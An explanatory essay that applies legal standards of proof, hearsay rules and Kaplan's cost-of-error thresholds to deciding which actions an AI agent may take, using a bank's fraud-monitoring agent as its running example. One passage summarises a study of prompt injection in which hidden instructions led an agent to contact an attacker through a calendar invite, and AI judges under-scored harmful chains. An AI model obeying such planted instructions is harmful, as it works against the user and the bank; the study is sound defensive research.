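# Legal standards of proof as a model for authorising AI agents' actions

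## Standards of proof, hearsay and AI agents: the basics

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence for a claim must be before a decision-maker acts on it. Police and courts in the United States use several standards, and graver actions generally require stronger evidence. An officer needs less evidence to stop someone briefly on the street than to search that person's house, and a search requires less evidence than a conviction. US courts also have rules of admissibility, which keep some evidence from the jury. One of these rules bars many second-hand statements.

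Standards of proof and hearsay rules might both be useful for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending messages, moving money or changing records. An agent often acts on a statement that another AI system produced, so somebody has to decide which statements are good enough grounds for which actions. Evidence law, philosophy and recent work on agents each contain part of an answer modelled on the law.

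### The US ladder, from a street stop to a conviction

The standard for a brief police stop is reasonable suspicion, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a plainclothes detective in Cleveland, watched two men take turns walking past the same shop window and looking in, five or six times each. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he approached them and a third man who had joined them, patted down their clothes and found revolvers on two of the three. The trial court thought he clearly lacked grounds to arrest anyone before the pat-down, but the Supreme Court upheld the search. An officer in McFadden's position must have "specific and articulable facts" and reasonable inferences from them, which is more than a hunch but less than an arrest requires.

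Such limited evidence permits only a small intrusion. The Court asked whether the search was justified when it began and whether it went further than that justification allowed. McFadden felt the outside of the men's clothing and reached inside only where he had felt a gun. He felt nothing on the third man, so he did not reach inside his clothing. He decided alone and on the spot, and a judge reviewed the decision afterwards. Justice William O. Douglas, the only dissenter, objected that this gave the police more power than a magistrate has, since a magistrate cannot issue a warrant without probable cause.

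Probable cause is the standard for arrests and search warrants. For an arrest, the US Supreme Court's *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) describes it as facts that would lead a prudent person to believe that the suspect had committed, or was committing, an offence. For a search, the police must show a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, puts probable cause above reasonable suspicion but notes that the claim need not be more likely true than false. A magistrate can therefore lawfully approve a search that will probably turn up nothing. Speculation is still not enough. In one case the briefing describes, a man brandished a gun at a Waffle House and the police obtained a warrant to search his girlfriend's home. The courts held the warrant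 invalid because the application contained nothing to connect the incident with her home. Probable cause can also go stale, when evidence that was once good no longer shows that anything is there.

The police normally need a magistrate's approval before a search. For an arrest, an officer may judge probable cause on the scene, but that judgement justifies only a short detention. *Gerstein* began with men in custody in Dade County, Florida, where a prosecutor's charge could keep someone in jail for a month or more before any judge considered the evidence. The Court held that a judicial officer must find probable cause before any extended detention. It reasoned that waiting for a magistrate before an arrest could let the suspect escape, but once he is in custody that danger has gone, and the harm to him, such as losing his job, grows. The standard is still probable cause, but a magistrate must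 now apply it instead of the officer.

Trials have three standards of their own. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court placed them on a continuum and explained that a standard of proof sets how confident the judge or jury should be and divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. In an ordinary civil suit over money, the standard is preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim must be more likely true than not, and the two sides bear the risk about equally.

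In *Addington*, the US Supreme Court chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence. Frank Addington's mother had petitioned to have him confined indefinitely in a Texas mental hospital, and a jury had to decide whether he was mentally ill and needed to be there. A Texas appeal court required proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the state's supreme court thought a preponderance was enough. The US Supreme Court rejected both. It considered a preponderance too low because someone who may lose his liberty should not have to bear the risk of error equally with the state. But psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and people who needed treatment would go without. The Court added that doctors and relatives continue to watch a patient after commitment, so they have a chance to correct a mistake. Its choice of standard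 therefore depended on what the state could realistically prove and whether an error could be undone, as well as on the gravity of the action.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court made this an explicit constitutional rule in *In re Winship* (1970), a case about a 12-year-old boy who, a New York judge found, had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the evidence did not amount to proof beyond reasonable doubt, but he applied the statute and sent the boy to a training school, where he might have stayed for six years. The Supreme Court reversed. The case shows unusually clearly how the choice of standard can decide the outcome.

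Nobody designed these five standards as a single ladder. The continuum in *Addington* covers only the three trial standards, and the two police standards grew out of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The National Constitution Center's *Terry v. Ohio* reprints a passage in which Chief Justice Earl Warren reports one side of a public debate, which held that police need "an escalating set of flexible responses" matched to how much they know. That passage is the closest the street-stop case comes to a general principle, and the Court's holding was much narrower. The ladder is also not universal, since English courts mainly use two trial standards, the balance of probabilities in civil cases and proof that makes the jury sure of guilt in criminal ones, with no regular middle step.

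It is also uncertain how well the people who apply the standards can tell them apart. In *Addington*, the Court admitted that it knew of no directly relevant studies of jurors, and guessed that jurors understood the middle standard least. Judges have mostly declined to attach percentages to the standards. Justice John Marshall Harlan, concurring in *Winship*, quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that no one had yet invented a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. Harlan nevertheless thought that the standards communicated different degrees of confidence.

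### Standard, burden and admissibility

People often use "standard of proof" and "burden of proof" interchangeably, but the standard is how strong the evidence must be, while the burden determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. The burden usually lies with whoever brings the case, which is the prosecution in a criminal trial and the plaintiff in a civil one. In *Davis v. United States* (1895), which the Supreme Court recalled in *Winship*, a trial judge had told jurors to convict a man of murder if the evidence about his sanity was evenly balanced. This instruction put the burden of proof on the defendant. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the prosecution had to remove reasonable doubt, and the defendant did not have to prove anything.

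Admissibility is whether the judge or jury may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence should count if they may. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, as amended to December 2024, require judges to run jury trials so that, as far as practicable, jurors do not learn of inadmissible evidence. Some grounds for exclusion have nothing to do with reliability. The revolvers in *Terry* were real, and the defendants wanted them excluded only because of how the detective had found them. US courts exclude evidence from unlawful searches largely to discourage the police from carrying out such searches.

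Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. Suppose a witness to a car accident tells her brother that the blue car ran a red light, and the brother repeats this in court. His testimony is hearsay if it is offered to prove that the car ran the light. It is not hearsay if it is offered only to prove that his sister was conscious after the crash, because the fact that she spoke shows she was conscious, even if she was wrong about the car. Rule 802, as reproduced by Indiana University, makes hearsay inadmissible unless a federal statute or another rule allows it, and there are many exceptions. Courts distrust hearsay mainly because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Rule 801 defines hearsay in terms of statements by a "person", which makes the definition harder to apply when the speaker is a machine.

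How strictly the law screens evidence depends on what the decision is for. A magistrate deciding on probable cause can rely on hearsay and written statements without hearing from the other side, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Gerstein*, whereas a jury deciding guilt hears only evidence that the trial rules allow. In *Illinois v. Gates*, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, the police had an anonymous letter accusing people of a crime. The letter might not have justified a search warrant by itself, but investigators had checked several of its predictions and found them correct. The Court held that the letter and the checks together could amount to probable cause.

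### AI agents and permission checks

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. It acts through software tools, which might fetch a web page, click a button or, in a bank, release a payment. The essay distinguishes what an agent can do from how much it does without its user. An agent with many powerful tools may have to ask before each step, while one that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised. Developers choose how independently an agent works, and they need not give it more independence because its model is more capable.

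A permission check determines whether an action the agent proposes may run, must wait for a person, or should be blocked. The check may be a few lines of code, another AI model, a human reviewer or some mixture. The person at such a check is an approver, one of the essay's five user roles (the others are operator, collaborator, consultant and observer).

Agents also use one another. In the essay's example, someone asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to an agent with specialised medical knowledge and works the reply into its answer. The chatbot has only text from another system, and has not examined a patient or read any test results itself. If the chatbot could also book appointments or order drugs, it would do so on the basis of that text. An agent in this position is more like the police with the anonymous letter than like McFadden, who saw the men at the window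 himself.

### A claim about a bank account

Suppose a bank has an AI agent that manages customer accounts. A second model, which monitors transactions for fraud, sends it a claim that an intruder has taken over a customer's account. The agent can log the claim, ask the customer, hold one payment, lock the account, close it, or report the customer to the police. If the bank copied the legal ladder by matching each action to the nearest thing that police or courts do, it might arrive at the scheme below, which is an illustration and not a recommendation.

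| Action | Nearest legal counterpart | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the claim | An officer noting what he sees | Nothing beyond the claim | The agent |
| Ask the customer | An officer questioning a passer-by | Nothing beyond the claim | The agent |
| Hold one payment | A brief stop | Reasonable suspicion | The agent, with later review |
| Lock the account | An arrest | Probable cause | The agent at first, then promptly a person |
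| Close the account | A civil dispute over money | Preponderance of the evidence | A person, beforehand |
| Report the customer to the police | A civil accusation of fraud | Clear and convincing evidence | A person, beforehand |

The scheme leaves out proof beyond reasonable doubt because nothing a bank can do amounts to a criminal conviction. The bare claim would allow the agent only to log it and ask the customer. To place a hold, the agent would need specific facts. It would have them if the monitoring model added that someone changed the phone number on the account this morning from an unfamiliar device and set up a large payment to a new recipient an hour later.

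The fit is poor in places. Asking a question on the street is nearly harmless, but if an intruder has changed the phone number, the bank's question goes to the intruder, who can answer it. In the last row, the customer is a victim if the claim is true, so a report against the customer needs a further claim that he or she took part in the fraud. Police also accept reports on much weaker grounds than clear and convincing evidence, since a report only starts an inquiry.

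The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Here, the bank has to choose whether the payment goes through by default. Criminal law resolves doubt in favour of the accused, but either mistake by the bank's agent can hurt the same customer, who may lose her savings if the agent waits or miss her rent if it acts. In that respect, the bank's situation is closer to *Addington*, where wrongly releasing a sick man could also hurt him, than to *Winship*.

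There are five main views of what the bank should take from the law:

- A standard of proof is a probability, and the bank should set one for each action by weighing the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of failing to act.
- Even a high probability is not enough if it comes only from how often intruders take over accounts of this kind, with no evidence about this particular account.
- Proof is a comparison of explanations, so the agent should ask whether a takeover accounts for the facts better than, say, a customer on holiday with a new phone.
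- The monitoring model's claim is hearsay, or near enough, and should not support serious action until someone has a way to test it.
- Degrees of proof suit juries better than software, and each action should instead have a fixed list of required evidence, such as the customer's confirmation from a phone number that the bank already held.

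## The view that a standard of proof is a probability set by the costs of error

Legal probabilism is the view that probability theory can describe legal proof, and that a standard of proof is a minimum probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives typical figures: more than 50% for a preponderance of the evidence, perhaps 75 to 80% for clear and convincing evidence, and perhaps 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. On this view, the bank's agent would take an action whenever the probability that the monitoring model's claim is true meets the minimum set for that action.

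The main argument for the view is that anyone who acts under uncertainty has to trade one kind of mistake against another. If the bank holds more payments, it stops more thefts but annoys more honest customers. Any rule it adopts makes that trade, so it may as well choose the trade deliberately. Doctors and patients decide on a treatment by weighing how likely the illness is, how much the treatment would help a sick patient and how much it would harm a healthy one. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that it would be absurd to decide instead by a slogan about how many healthy people may suffer side effects to save one sick person. He thinks the law should weigh its decisions as doctors and patients do.

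### From costs to a threshold

The legal scholar John Kaplan worked out the basic formula in a 1968 article, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* summarises for philosophy students. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C_wrong the cost of acting on a false claim, and C_miss the cost of not acting on a true one. If the agent acts, it makes a mistake only when the claim is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

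(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which fits an ordinary civil suit. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threshold of 50% minimises the expected number of mistakes, whatever the mix of cases. A court that demands 91% therefore accepts more mistakes overall to reduce wrongful convictions.

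The simple formula can include the benefits of correct decisions if each cost is the difference in outcome between the wrong decision and the right one. When a bank decides whether to hold a payment, for example, C_miss is what the customer loses if the bank fails to stop a theft, minus anything she would have lost even if the bank had stopped it.

The US Supreme Court reasoned in much this way, without the algebra, in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982). The case concerned how strong the evidence must be before a state permanently ends parents' rights over their children. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) describes how the majority compared the two possible mistakes. If the state wrongly fails to end the parents' rights, the child stays in a foster home or an institution and cannot yet be adopted. If it wrongly ends them, the parents lose the child for good. The majority therefore required clear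 and convincing evidence. The dissenting justices also weighed both sides' interests, but they thought the state had balanced them properly and would have accepted a preponderance of the evidence.

People who disagree about the costs of error can arrive at very different thresholds. *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* collects traditional sayings about how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent person. John Adams, defending soldiers after the Boston Massacre in 1770, said five. The usual number is ten, and earlier writers mention 20 and 99. If each number is the ratio of the cost of a false conviction to the cost of a false acquittal, the thresholds are 83%, 91%, 95% and 99%.

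The sayings sound like guarantees about results, but a threshold cannot guarantee results, because the number of mistakes of each kind also depends on the claims that come in. Suppose a bank uses a threshold of 90% and its probabilities are accurate. If it receives 1,000 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, it acts on all of them, wrongs 50 customers and misses no thefts. If the claims are each 85% likely to be true, it acts on none of them, wrongs nobody and misses 850 thefts.

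### The bank's thresholds

The table applies the formula to three of the bank's actions, using invented dollar costs. The first two actions depend on the claim that there was a takeover. The third, the police report, depends on the further claim that the customer took part in the fraud.

| Action | Cost of acting on a false claim | Cost of not acting on a true claim | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
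| Hold one payment | 5 | 500 | About 1% |
| Close the account | 2,000 | 500 | 80% |
| Report the customer to the police | 20,000 | 1,000 | About 95% |

A threshold of 1% is justified here, even though almost every hold at that level will be a mistake. Suppose the bank receives 101 claims and exactly one is true. Holding all 101 payments costs 100 honest customers $5 each, or $500 in total, and saves the one victim $500, so the costs and savings are equal. If more than one in 101 claims is true, holding the payments is worthwhile.

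These thresholds are only as accurate as the cost estimates behind them. If the held payment is the customer's rent, and missing it costs her $200 in fees and trouble, the threshold for a hold rises from 1% to 29%. If a mistaken police report usually ends after one phone call and costs the customer $2,000 rather than $20,000, the threshold for a report falls from 95% to 67%.

The cost of not acting also depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent has already held the suspicious payment, most of the money is safe, and leaving the account open might risk only $50 instead of $500. The threshold for closing the account then rises from 80% to 98%, so the bank can't set a threshold for each action in isolation. A bank does have an advantage over a court, because it can take a partial measure such as holding a payment for an hour or releasing half of it. MIT OpenCourseWare points out that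 a court usually cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. A bank that must refund stolen money, but pays nothing to customers it wrongly locks out, will save money by acting on very weak claims. If it enters only its own losses, the formula will set a threshold low enough to allow this. Lawyers have not settled the equivalent question for criminal trials. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, scholars still disagree, after more than half a century, about how good or bad each of the four outcomes is (convicting or acquitting someone who is guilty or innocent), and even about which equations are right.

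### The numbers judges and jurors give

If standards of proof are probabilities, people who apply them should be able to say roughly what the probabilities are. In 1981 McCauliff sent a questionnaire to all federal judges, and 195 responded, though not all of them answered every question. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a later survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a form at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation in the later survey, a measure of how widely the answers varied.

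| Standard | Average, 1981 | Average, 2007–2012 | Standard deviation, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

The averages support the probabilists fairly well. Both groups of judges put the five standards in the expected order, and the averages for the three trial standards hardly changed in about 30 years. The formula can also be used to work out from an average how much worse one error is than the other. A threshold of 90% implies that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a threshold of 75% implies that it is three times as bad.

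Individual judges agree much less than the averages suggest, especially about the police standards. In McCauliff's survey, answers for probable cause ranged from 10% to 90%. This is a problem for applying the lower standards to AI agents, which would use them most often, for quick and limited actions such as holding a payment. The later survey's averages for probable cause and preponderance are also less than five percentage points apart, although the law treats probable cause as the lower standard.

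Jurors may understand the standards differently from judges. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) compared judges' answers with those of 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 students. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 8.9 on average and preponderance of the evidence at 6.1. The jurors put them at 7.9 and 7.7, so for them the criminal and civil standards were almost the same.

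Many people also want certainty. Nearly a third of the judges in that study put the reasonable doubt standard at 10 out of 10, as did 25 of the 69 jurors. In New Law Journal's *How sure is ‘sure’?*, Michael Zander reports that about half of the members of the English public in his earlier research required 100% certainty before convicting. A court that required this could never convict, because the evidence always leaves some chance of a mistake. In the formula, a threshold of 100% means that a wrongful conviction is infinitely worse than a wrongful acquittal.

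Kaplan's theory implies that the threshold should rise with the seriousness of the charge, at least if the harm of a wrongful conviction, relative to that of a wrongful acquittal, is greater for murder than for lesser crimes. The law officially applies one criminal standard to every offence. In Simon and Mahan's study, the judges' answers nearly followed the law, with medians of 9.2 for murder and 8.7 for petty larceny. The jurors' answers varied more, with medians of 9.5 and 7.5. English jurors may also require more proof for serious charges. LSE's *A vague concept* (2026), which announces a survey on how people understand the criminal standard, suggests that judges may need to tell juries that the standard does not vary with the offence.

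All these surveys record what people say about a standard in the abstract, and people may decide real cases differently. There is some evidence that numbers affect decisions. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1985 experiment in which students acted as jurors. Changing the legal definition of the standard made no difference to their verdicts, but when the researchers stated the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, higher numbers produced more acquittals. In Simon and Mahan's mock trial, 51% of jurors initially voted guilty when asked only for a verdict, compared with 38% of those who first had to estimate the probability of guilt. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance, although students in the mock trial showed a similar gap.

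The survey figures also differ sharply from the bank's calculated thresholds. The judges' averages for the standards that the legal ladder suggested are about 30 to 42% for a hold, 55% for a closure and 75% for a police report, while the formula gave 1%, 80% and 95%. A probabilist would say that the legal labels were only ever a rough guide to the costs of error, and that a bank able to estimate its own costs should use those estimates instead.

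### Why courts refuse to give a number

Most judges reject this approach for trials. More than 90% of those in Simon's survey opposed a system in which the court would turn jurors' probability estimates into verdicts. The best-known ruling against it is the Supreme Court of Nevada's *McCullough v. State* (1983). During jury selection, the trial judge explained the standards on a scale from zero to ten, putting probable cause at about one, the civil standard at just over five and reasonable doubt at about seven and a half. The jury convicted McCullough, and the Nevada Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

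The court called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and said that putting a number on it may lower the prosecution's burden and is likely to confuse jurors. It worried that the jury might have thought a 75% chance of each fact was enough. If a charge depends on three independent facts that are each 75% likely, the chance that all three are true is only 42%. The ruling also had grounds other than the scale, because Nevada law forbade judges to give jurors any definition of reasonable doubt except the one in the statute, and this judge had given a second improper instruction. The number was also unusually low. A figure of 95% would have been closer to what other judges think the standard means, though the court's general objection would still apply.

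Other courts have objected to numbers for different reasons. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that probable cause cannot be reduced to a percentage because it depends on all the circumstances. Judge Richard Posner, who readily applied economics to law, wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help investors and gamblers but were unlikely to help juries. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* also describes a case in which a court did rely on numbers. A robbery victim in Washington, D.C., had rated her certainty about a suspect at "seven or eight" out of ten, and her identification was the only evidence against him. In 2004 an appeals court overturned the finding of guilt, partly because the judges in Simon and Mahan's study had said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires a higher probability than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard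 "a search for fool's gold".

Kaplan himself did not want to give jurors a number. Telling them to convict at 99.5% would seem to imply that one wrongful conviction in 200 is acceptable. He also thought no single number could be correct, because the right one would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. Laurence Tribe, a law professor, objected more broadly in 1971 that jurors who think they are applying a formula may stop exercising humane judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a threshold can reflect how bad each kind of error would be in the particular case, so nobody has to apply it mechanically.

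Some of these objections matter less for an AI agent. Ordinary software will not misunderstand "80%", and it will apply the figure the same way every time. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) presents *McCullough* to AI researchers as a case where the law deliberately declined to quantify a standard, and argues that reasonable behaviour cannot be neatly quantified in advance for every context. That may be true, but a permission check that compares a score with a cut-off uses a number whether or not anyone has thought about it. Tribe's worry is harder to dismiss. A juror might notice that applying a rule would be cruel, whereas the bank's software will consider a customer's unpaid rent only if somebody has included it in the costs of error.

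The formula also needs a value for p. Courts have doubted whether evidence can supply one, and the same doubts apply to AI. A monitoring model may report 95% confidence when it is right only 70% of the time. Even an accurate 95% may seem a poor reason to accuse someone if it is based only on how often similar customers commit fraud.

### Matching the evidence to the action

The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin has proposed a sliding scale for police investigations. Under his proportionality principle, a more intrusive search needs a stronger justification. Opening someone's diary would need more justification than watching him on a public street, and there could be many levels between the two. In this basic form, the principle uses only one side of Kaplan's formula, because it takes into account the harm the search does but not the harm that would follow if the police did nothing.

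Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose something similar for AI agents. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions an agent may take without asking anyone. An action falls inside it only if the agent has understood the task, used permitted evidence, followed a permitted procedure and acted within its authority. Since an agent often can't be sure of all this, a second version of the envelope uses a probability:

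Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is a score for the severity of action a, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. In one of the paper's examples, an agent rebooking a business trip may reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller, but it needs approval to buy a ticket outside preset limits.

This is close to a standard of proof, but Kaplan's p is the probability that a claim is true, while the envelope uses the probability that an action is properly authorised. For example, a bank's agent could follow every rule, rely on an approved fraud model and still lock out an honest customer. The envelope's threshold also depends only on the severity of the action. If the amount at risk in a takeover rises from $500 to $8,000, Kaplan's threshold for closing the account falls from 80% to 20%, but the envelope's threshold stays the same unless the severity score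 includes the loss from doing nothing.

Armesto and Kolb give no values for α and no method for scoring severity. They present the paper as a conceptual framework, and they outline a benchmark but report no experiments. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops agent systems.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes and tests a scale for scoring severity. Its seven levels are based on whether the agent can undo the action, whether the action affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives someone new access or powers. L0 means no harmful effect, and L1 means that a safeguard blocked the attempt. At L2 the action affects only the user and is reversible, and at L3 it affects only the user but is irreversible. At L4 the action affects another person or shared data, and at L5 it expands someone's access. L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

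The test used 410 runs in a simulated office where an attacker had hidden instructions in the agent's data. In the main comparison without defences, only the oldest of the four models, GPT-4o mini, did anything harmful. When a defence removed the agent's email tool, the success rate of attacks on the usual pass-or-fail measure fell from 40% to zero. But in one run the agent still reached the attacker by inviting him to a calendar event, which the scale counts as L4. Three AI judges graded 188 of the runs and matched the rule-based scores 86 to 97% of the time. All three scored every L6 chain as only L4, so a bank that relied on such judges could miss a series of steps that becomes dangerous as it goes on.

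Owiredu-Ashley grades actions after they happen and doesn't set the level of evidence required to allow them. The rule-based scorer also counts an action as harmful only if it serves the attacker's goal, so an agent that locks an honest customer's account by mistake would score L0. A bank could drop that condition and use reversibility, scope and privilege to rank its actions in advance. But the levels don't measure the amount of harm, and irreversibly deleting a single email and irreversibly deleting a whole archive are both L3. Kaplan's formula requires an estimate of how much worse one mistake is than another, which the bank would still have to make itself.

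## The view that a high probability is not enough: naked statistical evidence

Naked statistical evidence gives the rate for a group but nothing specific to the event in question. The bank's monitoring model would supply such evidence if it showed only that intruders take over accounts like this one 96% of the time. Evidence that this morning's login came from a stolen device would be specific to this account, even if it made a takeover only 85% likely because customers sometimes get a stolen phone back. Both figures are above the 80% threshold that the cost formula gave for closing an account. Many lawyers and philosophers nevertheless think that a court should not decide a case on a bare rate, however high. If the same holds for a bank, it can't choose its agent's actions by probability alone.

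### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

Much of the debate goes back to an accident in February 1941. A bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car and did not stop. She did not see it clearly, and there were no other witnesses. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a regular line on the street, although private and chartered buses also used it. She lost, and in 1945 the state's highest court upheld the result in *Smith v. Rapid Transit*. The court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her somewhat, but held that this was not enough. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, finds this remarkable, because the bus more likely than not belonged to Rapid Transit, and the civil standard officially requires no more.

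Laurence Tribe simplified the case into a hypothetical in 1971. Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses in a town, Red Bus owns the rest, and the only witness to an accident is the victim, who is colour-blind. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions in which the chance of a mistake is the same. In the first, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies a Blue Bus. In the second, there is no eyewitness, but Blue Bus owns about 70% of the buses. Courts will typically find against the company only in the first version.

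In L. J. Cohen's 1977 example, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Each spectator is therefore 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, just over the civil threshold. If that were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 and win every time, including against the 499 who had paid. Charles Nesson moved the problem to criminal law in 1979. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard while one takes no part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict him on that evidence.

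Experiments have found the same reluctance in people who are not philosophers. Researchers call this the Wells effect, after Gary Wells's 1992 study of mock jurors (Ross, *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists experiments from 1999 and 2012 with similar findings, and people also show this reluctance outside the law. These results show how people react, but a simple bias against statistics could also produce them.

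Courts do sometimes rely on rates. In 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. (Martin Smith doubts that this evidence was purely statistical.) In the same year, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California court allowed liability according to market share because the patient couldn't show which manufacturer had made the doses of a drug that had caused cancer. British courts have accepted statistical evidence of risk against employers who exposed workers to asbestos. As Ross explains, demanding better evidence in such cases would defeat nearly every claim, including the good ones. A bank, by contrast, can usually get better evidence by checking the login records or telephoning the customer.

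### *Collins* and trial by mathematics

*People v. Collins* (1968) is the best-known warning against statistics in court, although the numbers in that case were also wrong. After a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964, the prosecution relied on a description of a blonde white woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache, in a yellow car. The prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume a rate for each feature:

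- a Black man with a beard, 1 in 10
- a man with a moustache, 1 in 4
- a white woman with blonde hair, 1 in 3
- a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 10
- an interracial couple in a car, 1 in 1,000
- a couple in a yellow convertible, 1 in 10

The product of these probabilities is 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins, who fitted the description, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction.

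The court objected to the multiplication, which is valid only if the features are independent, because men with beards often have moustaches. The rates also had no reliable source. Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million had been correct, it would have been the chance that a random innocent couple fitted the description, not the chance that a couple who fitted it were innocent. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, gives an example of this last mistake. If one man in 10 million has the killer's combination of features, and there are a billion men, 100 men have it. A defendant who matches is only 1% likely to be the killer if there is no other evidence.

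Better arithmetic would fix all of these errors, but Tribe's "Trial by Mathematics" (1971) raised a more basic objection. Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley had just published one of the first systematic accounts of how courts could use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Tribe accepted that all legal proof is ultimately probabilistic. According to Thomson, Tribe based the need for evidence about the individual on what a trial symbolises and expresses. That argument has little force against a bank that delays a customer's payment for an hour, since nobody treats the delay as a public judgement of her, but it has more force if the bank reports her to the police.

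### What a bare rate might lack

Thomson traces the difference to causation. She requires that the evidence cause the alleged fact, result from it, or share a cause with it. In her version of the bus case, a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road on a night when Red Cab runs six out of every ten cabs in town. Red Cab's share of the cabs doesn't meet her condition, but other evidence could. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain why one of them drove badly. If a witness says that the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. And if a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on shortly afterwards, and its driver was plainly drunk, his drunkenness could explain both that crash and Mrs Smith's accident.

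Statistical evidence can meet Thomson's condition. If the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant. Thomson doesn't think causal evidence is always more reliable, since an eyewitness may be wrong more often than a good statistic. She thinks it provides a kind of guarantee, without which a jury that reaches the right verdict is merely lucky. In another example, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at the same man, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five, and a single pellet kills him. A jury that convicts Tice of murder is probably right but, if so, only by luck. On Thomson's view, the standard of proof determines how sure the jury must be that it has a guarantee.

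The drunken party is a difficult example for Thomson. A party makes it more likely that a red cab will cause an accident, but so does putting more red cabs on the road. She would have to explain why only the party counts as a causal link.

Enoch and colleagues call a person's belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know that she has lost until she sees the result, even though she almost certainly has. Someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper does know, even if misprints leave her with the same one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed her numbers and she would not have believed that she had lost, whereas the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if one of Red Bus's vehicles had caused the accident, a good eyewitness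 would probably have reported a red bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

Sensitivity is a strict condition for verdicts, because no false belief can meet it. Ross imagines a court that hears many convincing eyewitnesses who all, improbably, turn out to be mistaken. The court arguably made the right decision on its evidence, but its belief was not sensitive. The same is true if the only eyewitness to the bus accident is colour-blind and nobody knows it. Michael Pardo and others prefer safety, the condition that the belief could not easily have been wrong. Safety usually also rules out reasonable but false verdicts, because philosophers generally count what actually happened as something that could easily have happened. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend sensitivity against Pardo's objections but remain sceptical that theories of knowledge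 should determine legal policy.

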